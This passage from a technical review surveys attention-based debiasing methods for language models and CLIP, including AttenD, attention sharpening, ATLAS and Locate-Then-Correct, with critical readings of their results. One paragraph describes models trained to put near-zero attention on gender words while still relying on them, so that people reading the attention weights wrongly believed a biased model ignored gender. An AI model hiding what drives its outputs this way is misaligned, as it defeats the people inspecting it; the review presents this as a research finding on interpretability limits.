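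Fine-tuning raised accuracy on BBQ to between 97.2% and 98.2% in the three models. On a separate test of implicit bias, the share of unbiased responses rose from 91.2% to 93.5% in Mistral, from 86.4% to 91.8% in Llama 3 and from 73.8% to 82.8% in Llama 3.1. General ability improved slightly in all three, whereas switching the columns off had damaged it.

The choice of columns mattered much less for fine-tuning than for switching columns off. Training the columns with the largest weights, regardless of their connection with bias, raised BBQ accuracy to between 97.1% and 97.9%. Training the columns selected for their connection with bias worked better when the prompt was written to discourage fair answers, with 93.8% against 84.4% in Mistral, but the difference in Llama 3.1 was less than a percentage point. On the implicit test, asking the two Llama models again with an instruction to avoid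 stereotypes worked about as well as fine-tuning them.

### When more information about race reduces bias

ROBIN is based on the assumption that a model will be fairer if its heads carry less information about the group. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where adding such information helped. They compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the further training that teaches a model to follow human values. When asked directly whether they agreed with negative associations about black people, the original model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time and the aligned model 8.1%. But when the models had to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", alignment raised the share of stereotypical pairings from 64.1% to 91.4% (an even split would be 50%).

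Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours, so nothing prompted it to avoid a racial stereotype. When they replaced these words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5%. They then took the internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the word-pairing prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a missing word referred to race or colour. In Llama 3 8B, the vectors from the aligned model pushed the answer towards colour, while those from the unaligned model left it nearly balanced.

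To test the explanation, researchers recorded the vectors for the same words in the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituted them while the aligned 8B model was doing the pairing task. Stereotypical pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The substitution worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. Since it changed no weights, the improvement can't come from new training. Repeating the test with vectors from a phrase about colour would be useful, because replacing the original vectors also removes any information they contained from the rest of the prompt.

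Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained the 8B model on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race. Stereotypical pairings fell to 42.3% when they trained only the early layers and to 58.7% when they trained only the late ones. They describe the early layers as more effective, but the two results are almost equally far from an even split. Early-layer training did leave fewer responses without a clear answer (3.7%, compared with 17.4% for late layers). It also lowered bias on direct questions from 61.1% to 11.5% and on BBQ from 46.5% to 26.4%. But many of the training answers discussed discrimination, so the model may have learned to talk about fairness as well as to recognise race.

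Some of the original pairings may not have been biased. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial, even when the model is treating the words as colours. Associating the colour black with guilt is different from associating black people with guilt, though a reader may not be able to tell which association produced an answer.

The result doesn't directly contradict ROBIN, because Jahan's four models had no alignment training and so had no learned caution about gender that removing the information could suppress. In an aligned model, the same edit might weaken a stereotype but also prevent the model from recognising that a question concerns a social group. Testing for this would require measuring implicit bias before and after the edit, since direct questions, which aligned models already answer well, might not reveal the change.

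## Changing how much attention each word receives

Another approach edits the attention weights A in z = AV and leaves the values V unchanged. The information about a group stays in place, but the edit changes how much the heads use it.

### Training a model to attend equally to every group

Gaci, Benatallah and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Pretrained Text Encoders by Paying Attention to Paying Attention*, looked for stereotypes in BERT's attention weights. They gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" and a second input containing only the words "he" and "she". In one example "doctor" attended much more to "he" than to "she", and in another "nurse" attended to "she".

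Their method, AttenD, retrains the model so that every word in the sentence gives the same weight to each group in the second input. The training loss has two parts:

loss = L_distil + λ L_equ

L_equ sums the squared differences between the weight each word gives to the first group and the weight it gives to every other group. L_distil compares attention within the original sentence to that of an unchanged copy of BERT, so that "doctor" keeps attending to "asked" and "nurse" as before. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

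In some training examples the second input consists of random words, and the model still has to copy the original attention. Otherwise it might learn to spread its attention evenly over any second sentence. When Gaci and colleagues left these examples out, the F1 score on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases fell from 92.3 to 80.4, compared with 91.2 when they included them.

AttenD lowered BERT's CrowS-Pairs score from 60.5 to 54.6 and its StereoSet stereotype score from 56.0 to 53.2, where 50 is ideal for both. The language modelling score fell from 83.7 to 82.3. Gaci and colleagues also tested whether a classifier built on BERT makes unfounded inferences. For example, "The driver owns a van" neither implies nor contradicts "The man owns a van", so the right answer is "neutral". With AttenD, the average probability of that answer rose from 36% to 66% for gender, from 76% to 92%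 for race and from 43% to 69% for religion.

Gaci and colleagues take this as a sign that reducing bias in attention also reduces it in predictions, but one of their comparisons makes that less certain. Counterfactual data augmentation, which trains a model on extra text with the group words swapped, raised the gender figure to 64%, almost as high as AttenD did. Yet by their measure, it left BERT's attention to the genders slightly less equal than before. Predictions can evidently become fairer without more equal attention, so some of AttenD's improvement may come from other effects of the retraining.

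The measure is the correlation between the attention weights that a sentence's words give to two groups, so it can miss a consistent bias. If every word gave "he" exactly twice as much weight as "she", the correlation would still be perfect.

AttenD also equalises attention for words that do belong with one group, such as "pregnant" and "beard". Gaci and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on L_distil to preserve enough of the original meaning. KLAAD, a later method that *MASCRDM* (2026) uses as a baseline, trains the model to distribute its attention similarly over a stereotypical sentence and its anti-stereotypical counterpart.

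### Sharpening or flattening attention after training

The group that developed the single-head ranking for masking also found a way to change attention without retraining. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Attend More or Less?*, multiply all the attention scores in every layer by one number, β:

A = softmax(β QKᵀ / √d_k)

For three words with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights change as follows.

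| β | Weights | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 1.02 |
| 1 (unedited) | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 |

Entropy, the negative sum of each weight times its logarithm, measures how evenly the weights are spread. For three words, its maximum is 1.10, reached when β is 0 and all the weights are equal. As β grows, nearly all the weight goes to the word with the highest score.

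An older method, entropy-based attention regularization (EAR), trains models to spread their attention as evenly as possible, on the theory that a model that uses more of the context will rely less on a few stereotyped words. Zayed and colleagues argue that this should help if the model already attends to those words, but that if it doesn't, widening its attention will make it attend to them.

Suppose a head in a classifier of toxic comments assigns the scores above, with 2 for "she", 1 for an insult and 0 for another word. Flattening the attention with β = 0.5 lowers the weight of "she" from 0.67 to 0.51. If the insult scores 2 and "she" scores 1 instead, the same flattening raises the weight of "she" from 0.24 to 0.31, while sharpening with β = 2 lowers it from 0.24 to 0.12.

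Zayed and colleagues tried values of β from 0 to 10 on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. For each dataset, they kept the fairest setting that lowered the classifier's performance by less than 3%.

| Task | Best β for BERT | Best β for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism in 16,000 tweets | 0.5 | 4 |
| Toxicity in 160,000 Wikipedia comments | 0.3 | 9 |
| Toxicity in 1.8 million comments (Jigsaw) | 0.4 | 0.5 |

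BERT did best with flatter attention on all three tasks, while RoBERTa needed much sharper attention on two of them. A setting that suits one model can therefore be wrong for another on the same data. The explanation about the position of stereotyped words fits these results, but the main experiments measured only entropy and fairness, so they did not show which words gained or lost weight.

The measure of fairness was demographic parity, which is 1 minus the difference in how often the classifier flags sentences before and after their gender words are swapped. The best β improved it by 0.6% to 2.7%. EAR did worse in all six cases, with changes from −3.3% to +0.3%. But counterfactual data augmentation beat β in two of the three RoBERTa tests, and RoBERTa's gain on Jigsaw (0.60%, with a standard deviation of 0.64) is too small to rely on. The limit on lost performance matters because setting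 β to 0 also raised demographic parity but made the classifier less accurate.

Zayed and colleagues also tested the method on GPT-Neo, where it made continuations of prompts about various groups less toxic with little effect on language modelling. They report how much toxicity changed for each group but not the gap between groups, so the result is stronger evidence that the text became less toxic than that the model treated groups more equally.

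### How ATLAS chooses what to turn down

A single β changes every head in the model, but ATLAS (Attention-based Targeted Layer Analysis and Scaling) changes the attention weight on one person or group in three layers, and chooses the edit separately for each prompt. Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025) designed it in *Attention Speaks Volumes* for ambiguous comparative prompts, which mention two people or groups and ask the model to choose between them without enough information. In one prompt, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone.

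The measure of preference is the bias ratio,

b = P(more likely answer) / P(less likely answer)

which is 1 when the model has no preference. To average over N prompts, Adiga and colleagues convert the ratio to a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1/N) Σ exp(1 − bᵢ)

A ratio of 1 gives a score of 1, a ratio of 2 gives 0.37 and a ratio of 4 gives 0.05, so here a higher score means less bias.

ATLAS first runs the prompt once to find which person the model prefers as the answer. At the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, it records how much attention each layer gives to that person, averaged over the layer's heads. It then selects the three layers with the highest values. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention to the preferred person is strongest around layer 20, and in the other models it also tends to peak in about the last third of the layers.

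Adiga and colleagues found it more intuitive to edit the layers where attention to the two people differed most, but this worked less well in all 11 categories of BBQ (for age, the score was 0.609 instead of 0.746). This casts some doubt on the idea that unequal attention produces the preference.

ATLAS selects layers using only the first token of a name, which is also a problem when the name has several tokens. If a left-to-right model splits "grandfather" into "grand" and "father", the vector for "grand" cannot contain anything about "father", because the model has not reached that token yet. Attention to "grand" is therefore a poor measure of attention to the whole word.

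In the selected layers, ATLAS multiplies the weight that the last token gives to the preferred person by a factor λ. In the earlier example, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first belongs to the grandfather, λ = 0.5 lowers it to 0.33 and leaves the others unchanged. Unlike a change in β, the ATLAS formula does not move the lost weight to other words, so the total drops from 1 to about two thirds and the head draws less on the prompt overall.

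ATLAS chooses λ one layer at a time, starting with the layer with the most attention to the preferred person. It lowers λ from 1 to 0.01 in steps of about 0.1, stops when the bias ratio begins to rise, and keeps the best value before moving to the next layer. This takes at most 33 trials per prompt, whereas testing every combination of 11 values in three layers would take 1,331. For the Uber prompt in GPT-J, ATLAS chose 0.01 for layer 19 and 0.6 for layer 21.

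### Results of ATLAS on four models

Adiga and colleagues used more than 11,000 prompts from three datasets, BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and WinoGender. They took up to 1,000 prompts from each of BBQ's 11 categories. They rewrote the CrowS-Pairs sentences as questions, such as whether "Catholics" or "Protestants" should fill a blank in a sentence about disloyal Americans. WinoGender has 121 sentences about people such as a doctor and a patient, and the model had to choose "he" or "she" for a missing pronoun. The table shows the score before and after the edit, with the BBQ score averaged over its categories.

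| Model | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | WinoGender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.28 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.39 | 0.07 → 0.15 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 0.37 → 0.66 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.97 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 → 0.64 | 0.44 → 0.62 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.26 → 0.41 |

The score rose in every case. If all prompts had the same bias ratio, GPT-J's improvement on BBQ would correspond to a drop in that ratio from about 2 to 1.4. Adiga and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.28 points, but their averages for the individual models (0.313 for GPT-J, 0.190 for GPT-2 XL, 0.173 for Llama 2 and 0.127 for Llama 3) have a mean of only 0.20.

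They compared ATLAS with four other methods on BBQ, using GPT-J.

| Method | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
| LASER, which simplifies the model's weight matrices | 0.01 |
| A prompt that tells the model it is a fair and impartial judge | 0.02 |
| Context steering, which amplifies the effect of that prompt | 0.08 |
| PASTA, which shifts attention to the less likely answer in preselected heads | 0.20 |
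| ATLAS | 0.29 |
| ATLAS with the prompt about a fair judge | 0.33 |

This comparison favours ATLAS because the score is calculated from the same bias ratio that ATLAS optimises for each prompt. ATLAS tries up to 33 settings per prompt and keeps the ones that bring the ratio closest to 1. The search begins with the unedited model, so it can hardly make the score worse. For PASTA, Adiga and colleagues searched over only 11 strengths. A fairer comparison would choose PASTA's strength separately for each prompt too.

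The search accounts for only part of the improvement. When Adiga and colleagues ran it in three random layers, three from the middle of the ranking or the three at the bottom, the bias ratio fell less than it did with the top-ranked layers. They see this as evidence that bias is concentrated in the top-ranked layers, but part of the result follows from how they ranked the layers. Multiplying the attention to the grandfather by λ changes almost nothing in a layer where that attention is already close to zero, even if the layer contributes to the bias in some other way.

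Perplexity rose by 0.34% on average. An earlier version, which Adiga and colleagues posted in 2024, gave 0.82%. The detailed figures cover only GPT-J on BBQ and range from a fall of 1.4% to a rise of 2.0%. They are perplexities of the model's replies to the BBQ prompts, so they show that the replies are still fluent but are weak evidence about its other abilities. Damage to other tasks is less of a concern than with masking, because ATLAS leaves the model unedited for any prompt it isn't applied to.

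### What an even split can hide

The bias ratio always has the more likely answer in the numerator, so a preference for the grandson counts the same as a preference for the grandfather. This undermines one of Adiga and colleagues' checks. They conclude that the order of the two people doesn't matter because swapping it hardly changed GPT-J's score for age, which went from 0.309 to 0.295 before the edit and from 0.746 to 0.733 after it. But a model that always favoured the first person by two to one would also get the same score in both orders, and its preference would have nothing to do with age.

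The ratio also excludes every answer except the two names. The correct answer to an ambiguous BBQ question is "unknown", yet a model that gives each person a probability of 45% gets the same perfect score as one that gives each person 1% and "unknown" 98%. It is therefore unclear whether ATLAS makes a model more likely to answer "unknown".

An even split between the two people may not help the reader if the model always outputs its most likely answer. After the edit, GPT-J switched to the other person in 26% of the prompts about religion and 83% of those about race combined with social class. Adiga and colleagues present these switches as evidence that the edit changes biased preferences. But replacing "the grandfather" with "the grandson" still gives an answer that the prompt doesn't support. To show that the answers had become balanced, Adiga and colleagues would need to count how many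 followed the stereotype before and after the edit.

### Prompts without two competing answers

ATLAS cannot be applied to a request for a story about a nurse, because the prompt has no second candidate. ATLAS needs two candidates so that it can reduce attention to one and bring the ratio between them closer to 1. Adiga and colleagues list both this case and prompts that only imply a comparison as limitations.

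They wrote four prompts in which the answer is not one of the people. In one, the user has an Indian neighbour and a Japanese neighbour, and the model must answer whether the user's house smells of curry or sushi. Reducing attention to the neighbours helped only a little, but reducing attention to the options "curry" and "sushi" raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.70 in GPT-J and from 0.56 to 0.69 in Llama 3.

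Four prompts are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that ATLAS may just make the model less likely to copy a word into its answer by reducing attention to that word. If so, ATLAS would even out a choice between any two words, including two phone brands, without changing the association between old age and trouble with technology. Running ATLAS on prompts with no social content would test this.

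An even split is also wrong when the prompt makes the answer clear. If the story added that the grandfather had booked the ride while the grandson struggled with the phone, the model should clearly prefer the grandson. ATLAS has no component that distinguishes such prompts from ambiguous ones, so someone has to decide when to use it.

### Equal attention with unequal values

The attention output, z = AV, depends on the value vectors V as well as the attention weights A. Giving the same attention to a man as to a woman therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's representations of the two texts will be very close or its predictions identical, as Gaci and colleagues claim it does.

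Suppose an attention head processing "doctor" gives a weight of 0.3 to "he" in one sentence and 0.3 to "she" in an otherwise identical one. If the value of "he" is (1, 0) and the value of "she" is (−1, 0), the two outputs differ by 0.3 × (2, 0) = (0.6, 0), and later layers can use that difference to process "doctor" differently in the two sentences. In general, when the weights are equal and only one word differs, the outputs differ by the weight times the difference between the two values, so they match only if the weight is zero or the values are the same.

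The lengths of the value vectors matter as well. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 20 contributes twice as much to the output as a weight of 1 on a value of length 1. For this reason, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

A model can still use a word whose attention weight is close to zero. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta et al., 2019) trained models to give very little attention to forbidden words, such as words that reveal gender. The models still relied on those words, and their accuracy barely fell. People who saw the manipulated attention weights believed that a gender-biased model was not using gender. In a transformer, an early layer could copy the gender of "she" into the vectors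 of neighbouring words, and later heads could then read it from those vectors while giving "she" itself no weight.

The same objection applies to detecting bias. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses attention to demographic words as one way to spot biased answers, but warns that attention does not show how the model uses the information.

If the problem is in the values, it makes sense to edit them directly. *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026) does this in Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose attention layers let each part of the picture draw on the words of the prompt. The method keeps the attention weights fixed and calculates the value that "doctor" would need for the output to match that of a more explicit prompt, such as one for a female doctor. It averages this correction over many prompts and applies it whenever the generator runs. Zhang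 and colleagues' results on language models also suggest that the values matter, because value columns were over-represented among those their method linked to fair answers.

Attention weights still matter. Lowering a weight reduces whatever the head copies from that word, good or bad, and ATLAS clearly changed the models' answers. Swapping "he" for "she" while holding all the attention weights at their original values would directly separate the two influences. Any remaining change in the prediction would have to pass through the values or the residual stream.

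### A transformer whose attention weights and values agree

Dong and Quan (2026) accept that equal attention can lead to unequal predictions in an ordinary transformer. In *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, they change the architecture to prevent this. Their model works on tables of data about bank customers or insurance policies. Each column, such as income or age group, takes the place of a word. They aim for counterfactual fairness, which means that the prediction should stay the same if only the sensitive column changes.

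The model turns each column into a single number and has no separate matrices for queries, keys and values. With the p numbers in a column vector E, after normalisation,

A = softmax(EEᵀ / √p), output = AE

Dong and Quan also remove the residual connection around the attention step, which would otherwise carry the sensitive information past it. Their model has a single attention head.

During training, a penalty called counterfactual attention regularization compares the attention for each customer with the attention for imaginary copies of that customer in every other age group:

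penalty = (1/C) Σᵢ ‖a(x) − a(x with age group i)‖²

Here a(x) lists the weights that all the columns give to the age column, and C is the number of age groups.

This works better than in an ordinary transformer because the same number is both the key and the value. Suppose income has the number 2, one age group has 1 and another has 3. Ignoring the normalisation and the division by √p, income's attention score for age is 2 for the first group and 6 for the second. The scores can be equal only if both age groups have the same number, which makes their values equal too. In an ordinary transformer, separate matrices produce the key and the value, so training can make the keys of two groups identical while their values stay different.

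Dong and Quan tested the penalty on their own model and on FT-Transformer, a standard transformer for tables. The models had to detect fraud among a million bank account applications, with age as the sensitive column, and predict claims on 235,636 business insurance policies, with credit score as the sensitive column. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a fraudulent application above an honest one. The other columns show how far predictions moved on average when only age or credit score changed.

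| Model | AUROC, fraud | Effect of age, fraud | Effect of credit score, claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 0.8955 | 0.0796 | 187.5 |
| FT-Transformer with penalty | 0.8945 | 0.0647 | 56.0 |
| Redesigned model | 0.8925 | 0.0734 | 92.8 |
| Redesigned model with penalty | 0.8910 | 0.0000 | 0.0 |

In FT-Transformer, the penalty removed 19% of the effect of age and 70% of the effect of the credit score. In the redesigned model, it removed both effects completely, with a small loss in accuracy. When Dong and Quan restored the residual connection, the AUROC rose to 0.8961, but the penalty lost most of its effect. This is good evidence that information bypasses the attention weights. The FT-Transformer results alone are less conclusive because they do not show how equal its attention had become.

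An effect of zero means that the trained model no longer uses the age column. Dong and Quan also tried deleting the column. The AUROC fell to 0.8826, and the gap in average predictions between age groups on the training data was 0.077, compared with 0.046 for the penalty. They suggest that the penalty also moves attention away from columns that stand in for age. It does so only partly, since the gap on new data was still 0.086, down from 0.100 without the penalty. The gap remains because counterfactual fairness changes the age column but leaves everything that correlates with age as it was.

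The design would be hard to transfer to language because a word needs a long vector, while a single number may be enough to represent an income. The penalty also works only on the first layer, where each weight still refers to a pair of columns. Versions with three or five layers made worse predictions, and Dong and Quan recommend using one layer. The model also has to learn from scratch, so the method can't correct an already trained language model.

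## Correcting attention heads in image models

Researchers have made similar edits to image models, mostly to CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors in the same space. Training moves each picture's vector closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, as measured by cosine similarity. CLIP can then classify images without further training. To tell waterbirds from landbirds, a user encodes "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" and picks the text whose vector is closer to the picture's. Because CLIP was trained on pictures and captions from the web, it also learned which backgrounds usually appear with which animals, and which genders with which jobs.

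### An image vector as a sum of head contributions

The image encoder in these experiments is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. An extra position, the class token, collects information from the patches, and its final vector represents the whole image. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, write this vector as a sum:

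image vector = starting term + contributions of all heads + contributions of all feed-forward layers

In CLIP, each attention head's contribution lies in the same space as the captions, so its dot product with a text vector shows how strongly the head supports that text. Islam and colleagues did something similar in language models by converting a head's output into scores for single words, but CLIP allows comparisons with whole descriptions, such as "energetic street scene".

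In an invented example, a positive score means "waterbird" and a negative score means "landbird". For a duck photographed in a forest, one head responds to the duck's shape and contributes +0.3, another responds to the trees and contributes −0.5, and everything else adds +0.1. The total is −0.1, so CLIP misclassifies the duck as a "landbird". Without the head that responds to trees, the total would be +0.4 and the classification would be correct.

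Few heads matter much in this sum. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of all feed-forward layers with their averages, the accuracy of ViT-L/14, a mid-sized model, fell only from 75.3% to 74.1% on a standard test. Doing the same to all but the last four attention layers also made little difference. Unlike ordinary masking, these edits don't disturb later layers, because they change only terms in the final sum. However, the sum doesn't show whether an early head influences the answer by passing information to later ones. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) adds that the formula doesn't apply directly to vision transformers with other kinds of attention, such as attention within small windows of the image.

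Gandelsman and colleagues developed an algorithm called TextSpan to find out what the late heads do. From about 3,500 descriptions, it picks the one along which a head's output varies most between images, removes that direction and repeats the search, building a list for each head. One head's list consisted of places, such as Rio de Janeiro and Cyprus, and others were about shapes, colours or numbers of objects. Many heads had no clear theme.

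Gandelsman and colleagues read the lists, picked out the heads concerned with location and replaced their contributions with averages. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.7% to 72.9% in ViT-L/14, from 45.6% to 57.5% in a smaller model and from 37.2% to 43.3% in a larger one. They also ablated ten random heads five times and reported the best result, which was 57.7% in ViT-L/14, 52.3% in the smaller model and 37.0% in the larger one. In the smaller model, the best random choice achieved more than half of the improvement. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) found that removing a single head can improve CLIP's general image search, raising average recall by up to 1.2%. An improvement after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated heads were biased, unless ablating random heads gives clearly worse results.

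### How Locate-Then-Correct selects and edits heads

Reading lists of descriptions is slow, and two people may disagree about what a head does. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with a comparison between right and wrong answers. The method is called Locate-Then-Correct, and the version of the paper accepted at the ICML 2026 conference is titled *Locate then Correct*.

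It uses only images of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the background conflicts with the bird. A wrong answer on these images suggests that the model relied more on the background, and a correct answer suggests that it relied more on the bird. When the background matches the bird, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used.

For each conflicting image, the method finds the head that pushed hardest towards the model's answer. (The printed notation refers to the correct class throughout, but the argument about wrong answers only works this way.) It then calculates how often each head came first among the wrong answers and among the correct ones:

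background score = share of wrong answers − share of correct answers

Suppose head A came first in 50% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones, and head B in 10% and 60%. Head A's background score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and head B's is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the method treats A as a background head and B as a bird head. It ignores differences below a threshold. In ViT-L/14 it selected one background head and two bird heads.

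Using only conflicting images to select heads made a large difference in the smallest model, ViT-B/16, but little or none in the two larger models. When Yeo and colleagues used all the images to select heads in ViT-B/16, the method misclassified background heads as bird heads and strengthened them. Worst-group accuracy was 15%, compared with 73.3% when they used only conflicting images.

The correction has two steps. The first replaces the output of each background head with its average over the dataset. The second strengthens the bird heads. Yeo and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds, encoded each pair of features with CLIP and subtracted one vector from the other. This gives a direction u that separates the two classes. The output z of a bird head then becomes

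z′ = z + u(z · u) / (u · u)

This reverses the sign in ROBIN's projection, so it doubles the component of z along u instead of removing it. With z = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), that component is (1.2, 1.6) and the result is (3.2, 2.6).

The step depends on the quality of the features. One of the paper's example pairs is "water background" and "land background", which is information the model should ignore. Adding the directions only to bird heads should limit the harm, because those heads carry little information about the background.

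### Results on backgrounds and gender

The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in percent. Roboshot removes misleading concepts from the whole image vector and strengthens helpful ones. A language model suggests both kinds of concept. Ortho-Cali edits the text vectors instead.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Location heads chosen by hand | 62.3 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
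| Roboshot | 57.5 | 70.5 | 60.7 |
| Ortho-Cali | 68.1 | 73.3 | 18.1 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| – ablation only | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| – strengthening only | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| – both steps on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |

Locate-Then-Correct raised accuracy on the worst group by 21 to 30 percentage points and also raised average accuracy in all three models, for example from 72.3% to 84.1% in ViT-L/14. The abstract reports a gain of more than 50% over other methods that need no training, but that figure matches the average relative improvement over the unedited models (about 52%). The lead over the best competing method was only 5.2, 1.3 and 10.6 points. The 1.3-point lead is uncertain because Gandelsman and colleagues reached 72.9% in a ViT-L/14 model by choosing heads by hand, 11 points more than Yeo and colleagues obtained when they repeated that method.

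Most of the improvement came from strengthening the bird heads. In ViT-L/14, strengthening alone raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points and ablation alone by 7. The choice of heads was essential, since applying both steps to random heads made every model worse. Adding the same helpful directions to the whole image vector also failed, with worst-group accuracy between 42.8% and 45.6%.

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether the ablated heads encode the background itself or its association with the bird. In ViT-B/16, ablating the head their method had selected harmed the model's ability to recognise land or water much less than ablating the head that mattered most for that task. This suggests that the selected head links backgrounds to types of bird, so removing it can weaken the association while leaving the model able to recognise backgrounds. They found no such separation for gender.

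Accuracy improved much less on CounterAnimal, a test with photographs of animals in unusual places, such as a polar bear on grass. It rose from 54.8% to 55.2%, from 66.1% to 66.3% and from 72.7% to 73.8% in the three models. All three competing methods lowered accuracy on this test.

For gender, Yeo and colleagues used generated pictures of men and women in 177 occupations. They selected heads using 25 occupations and tested the edit on the other 152. The table gives the difference in accuracy between pictures of men and women, in percentage points, first for the ten occupations with the largest gaps and then for all occupations.

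| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.0 / 16.3 | 54.7 / 12.9 | 67.7 / 15.2 |
| Ortho-Cali | 36.2 / 10.2 | 29.7 / 9.2 | 32.5 / 9.4 |
| Locate-Then-Correct | 10.0 / 9.4 | 18.0 / 9.8 | 27.4 / 10.1 |
| – ablation only | 43.9 / 10.9 | 43.7 / 10.7 | 59.5 / 12.4 |
| – both steps on random heads | 30.5 / 12.2 | 35.3 / 14.6 | 33.4 / 15.0 |

Locate-Then-Correct clearly did best on the ten worst occupations, but over all occupations it was about level with Ortho-Cali. The overall gap is the more reliable measure. In ViT-H/14, editing random heads halved the gap for the ten worst occupations but left the overall gap almost unchanged. Those ten are where the unedited model had the largest gaps, so almost any disturbance will tend to shrink them while opening gaps elsewhere. On the overall measure, editing the selected heads did better than editing random ones in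 every model. But a gap can also close because accuracy falls for both genders, and the comparison doesn't include accuracy.

### Gender and age in 42 professions

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues used head ablation to locate bias, but did not propose ablation as a correction. They tested a ViT-L/14 model on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions. The model classified 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors, and recognised only 13.4% of the women as doctors.

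They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted professions have the same distribution in every group and 1 if they depend on the group as strongly as possible. Gender made a significant difference in 19 professions and age in seven.

To find the heads responsible, they averaged each head's output over all pictures of a profession and compared the result with text vectors for the profession and for words such as "woman" or "elderly". They selected heads that leaned towards one demographic group more than any other and had some connection with the profession. This gave four heads for gender and three for age, all in the last few layers. The table compares them with matched random sets of heads.

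| Heads replaced by their average | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: none | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Gender: 4 selected | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Gender: 4 random, mean of 10 sets | 64.16% | 0.381 |
| Age: none | 64.30% | 0.224 |
| Age: 3 selected | 64.50% | 0.222 |
| Age: 3 random, mean of 10 sets | 63.87% | 0.226 |

The reduction in gender bias is only 5%, but it's far outside the range of the random sets, whose standard deviation was 0.002. The comparison somewhat favours the selected heads, because the researchers tried 2,400 combinations of two selection thresholds and kept the one that reduced bias most on the evaluation images without lowering accuracy. They acknowledge that this is circular and offer the random control as a safeguard, but they didn't run a similar search for the random sets.

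The effect was much larger for doctors. The share of female doctors the model recognised rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, while the share for men hardly changed (37.2% and 38.3%). Ablating a single head in the last layer accounted for 87% of the reduction in bias in this profession. Correct answers for nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model had identified some nurses correctly only because it associated women with nursing. Yasser and colleagues regard ablation as a diagnostic tool, since it can move errors from one group or profession to another and leave the model biased in a different way.

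Ablating the age heads did little. Before the edit, the model recognised 89.3% of young guards but only 44.8% of older ones, and the rate for older guards did not change afterwards. With only 29 older guards, the test could have missed a small improvement. Age bias may be spread over many heads, or the text comparison may be bad at finding the right ones. The head that mattered most for doctors was also one of the age heads, and ablating it made the age bias among guards slightly worse.

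In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) show that removing attention heads with a clear theme can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. They used TextSpan to find heads whose top five descriptions all concerned one concept, such as colours or animals, and switched them off in six CLIP models. They then used the models to search for pictures of 104 occupations and measured how far the results favoured one gender or race. In one ViT-B/16 model, the race score fell from 64.6 to 55.6 and the gender score from 40.2 to 38.2, but accuracy on a 100-class image test fell from 68.2% to 51.7%. In three of the other models, the gender score changed by less than half a point.

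Madasu and colleagues conclude that the heads most useful to CLIP also carry its social biases. But they compared these heads with random ones only for accuracy, not for bias, so the lower bias scores could simply result from a less accurate search.

*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (ECIR 2026) describes a method that uses images labeled by group to find "expert" attention heads that encode demographic information. While the model runs, the method replaces these heads' output at the class token with either zeros or a demographic prototype, which is presumably a typical output for a group. If every image gets the same prototype, the head's output no longer distinguishes men from women but still resembles one that occurs in normal use. A prototype for one gender could push every image towards that gender, which an average over both would avoid. The researchers report that the method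 significantly reduces gender and ethnicity bias in image search and classification without harming performance.

### A head that attends to text on X-rays

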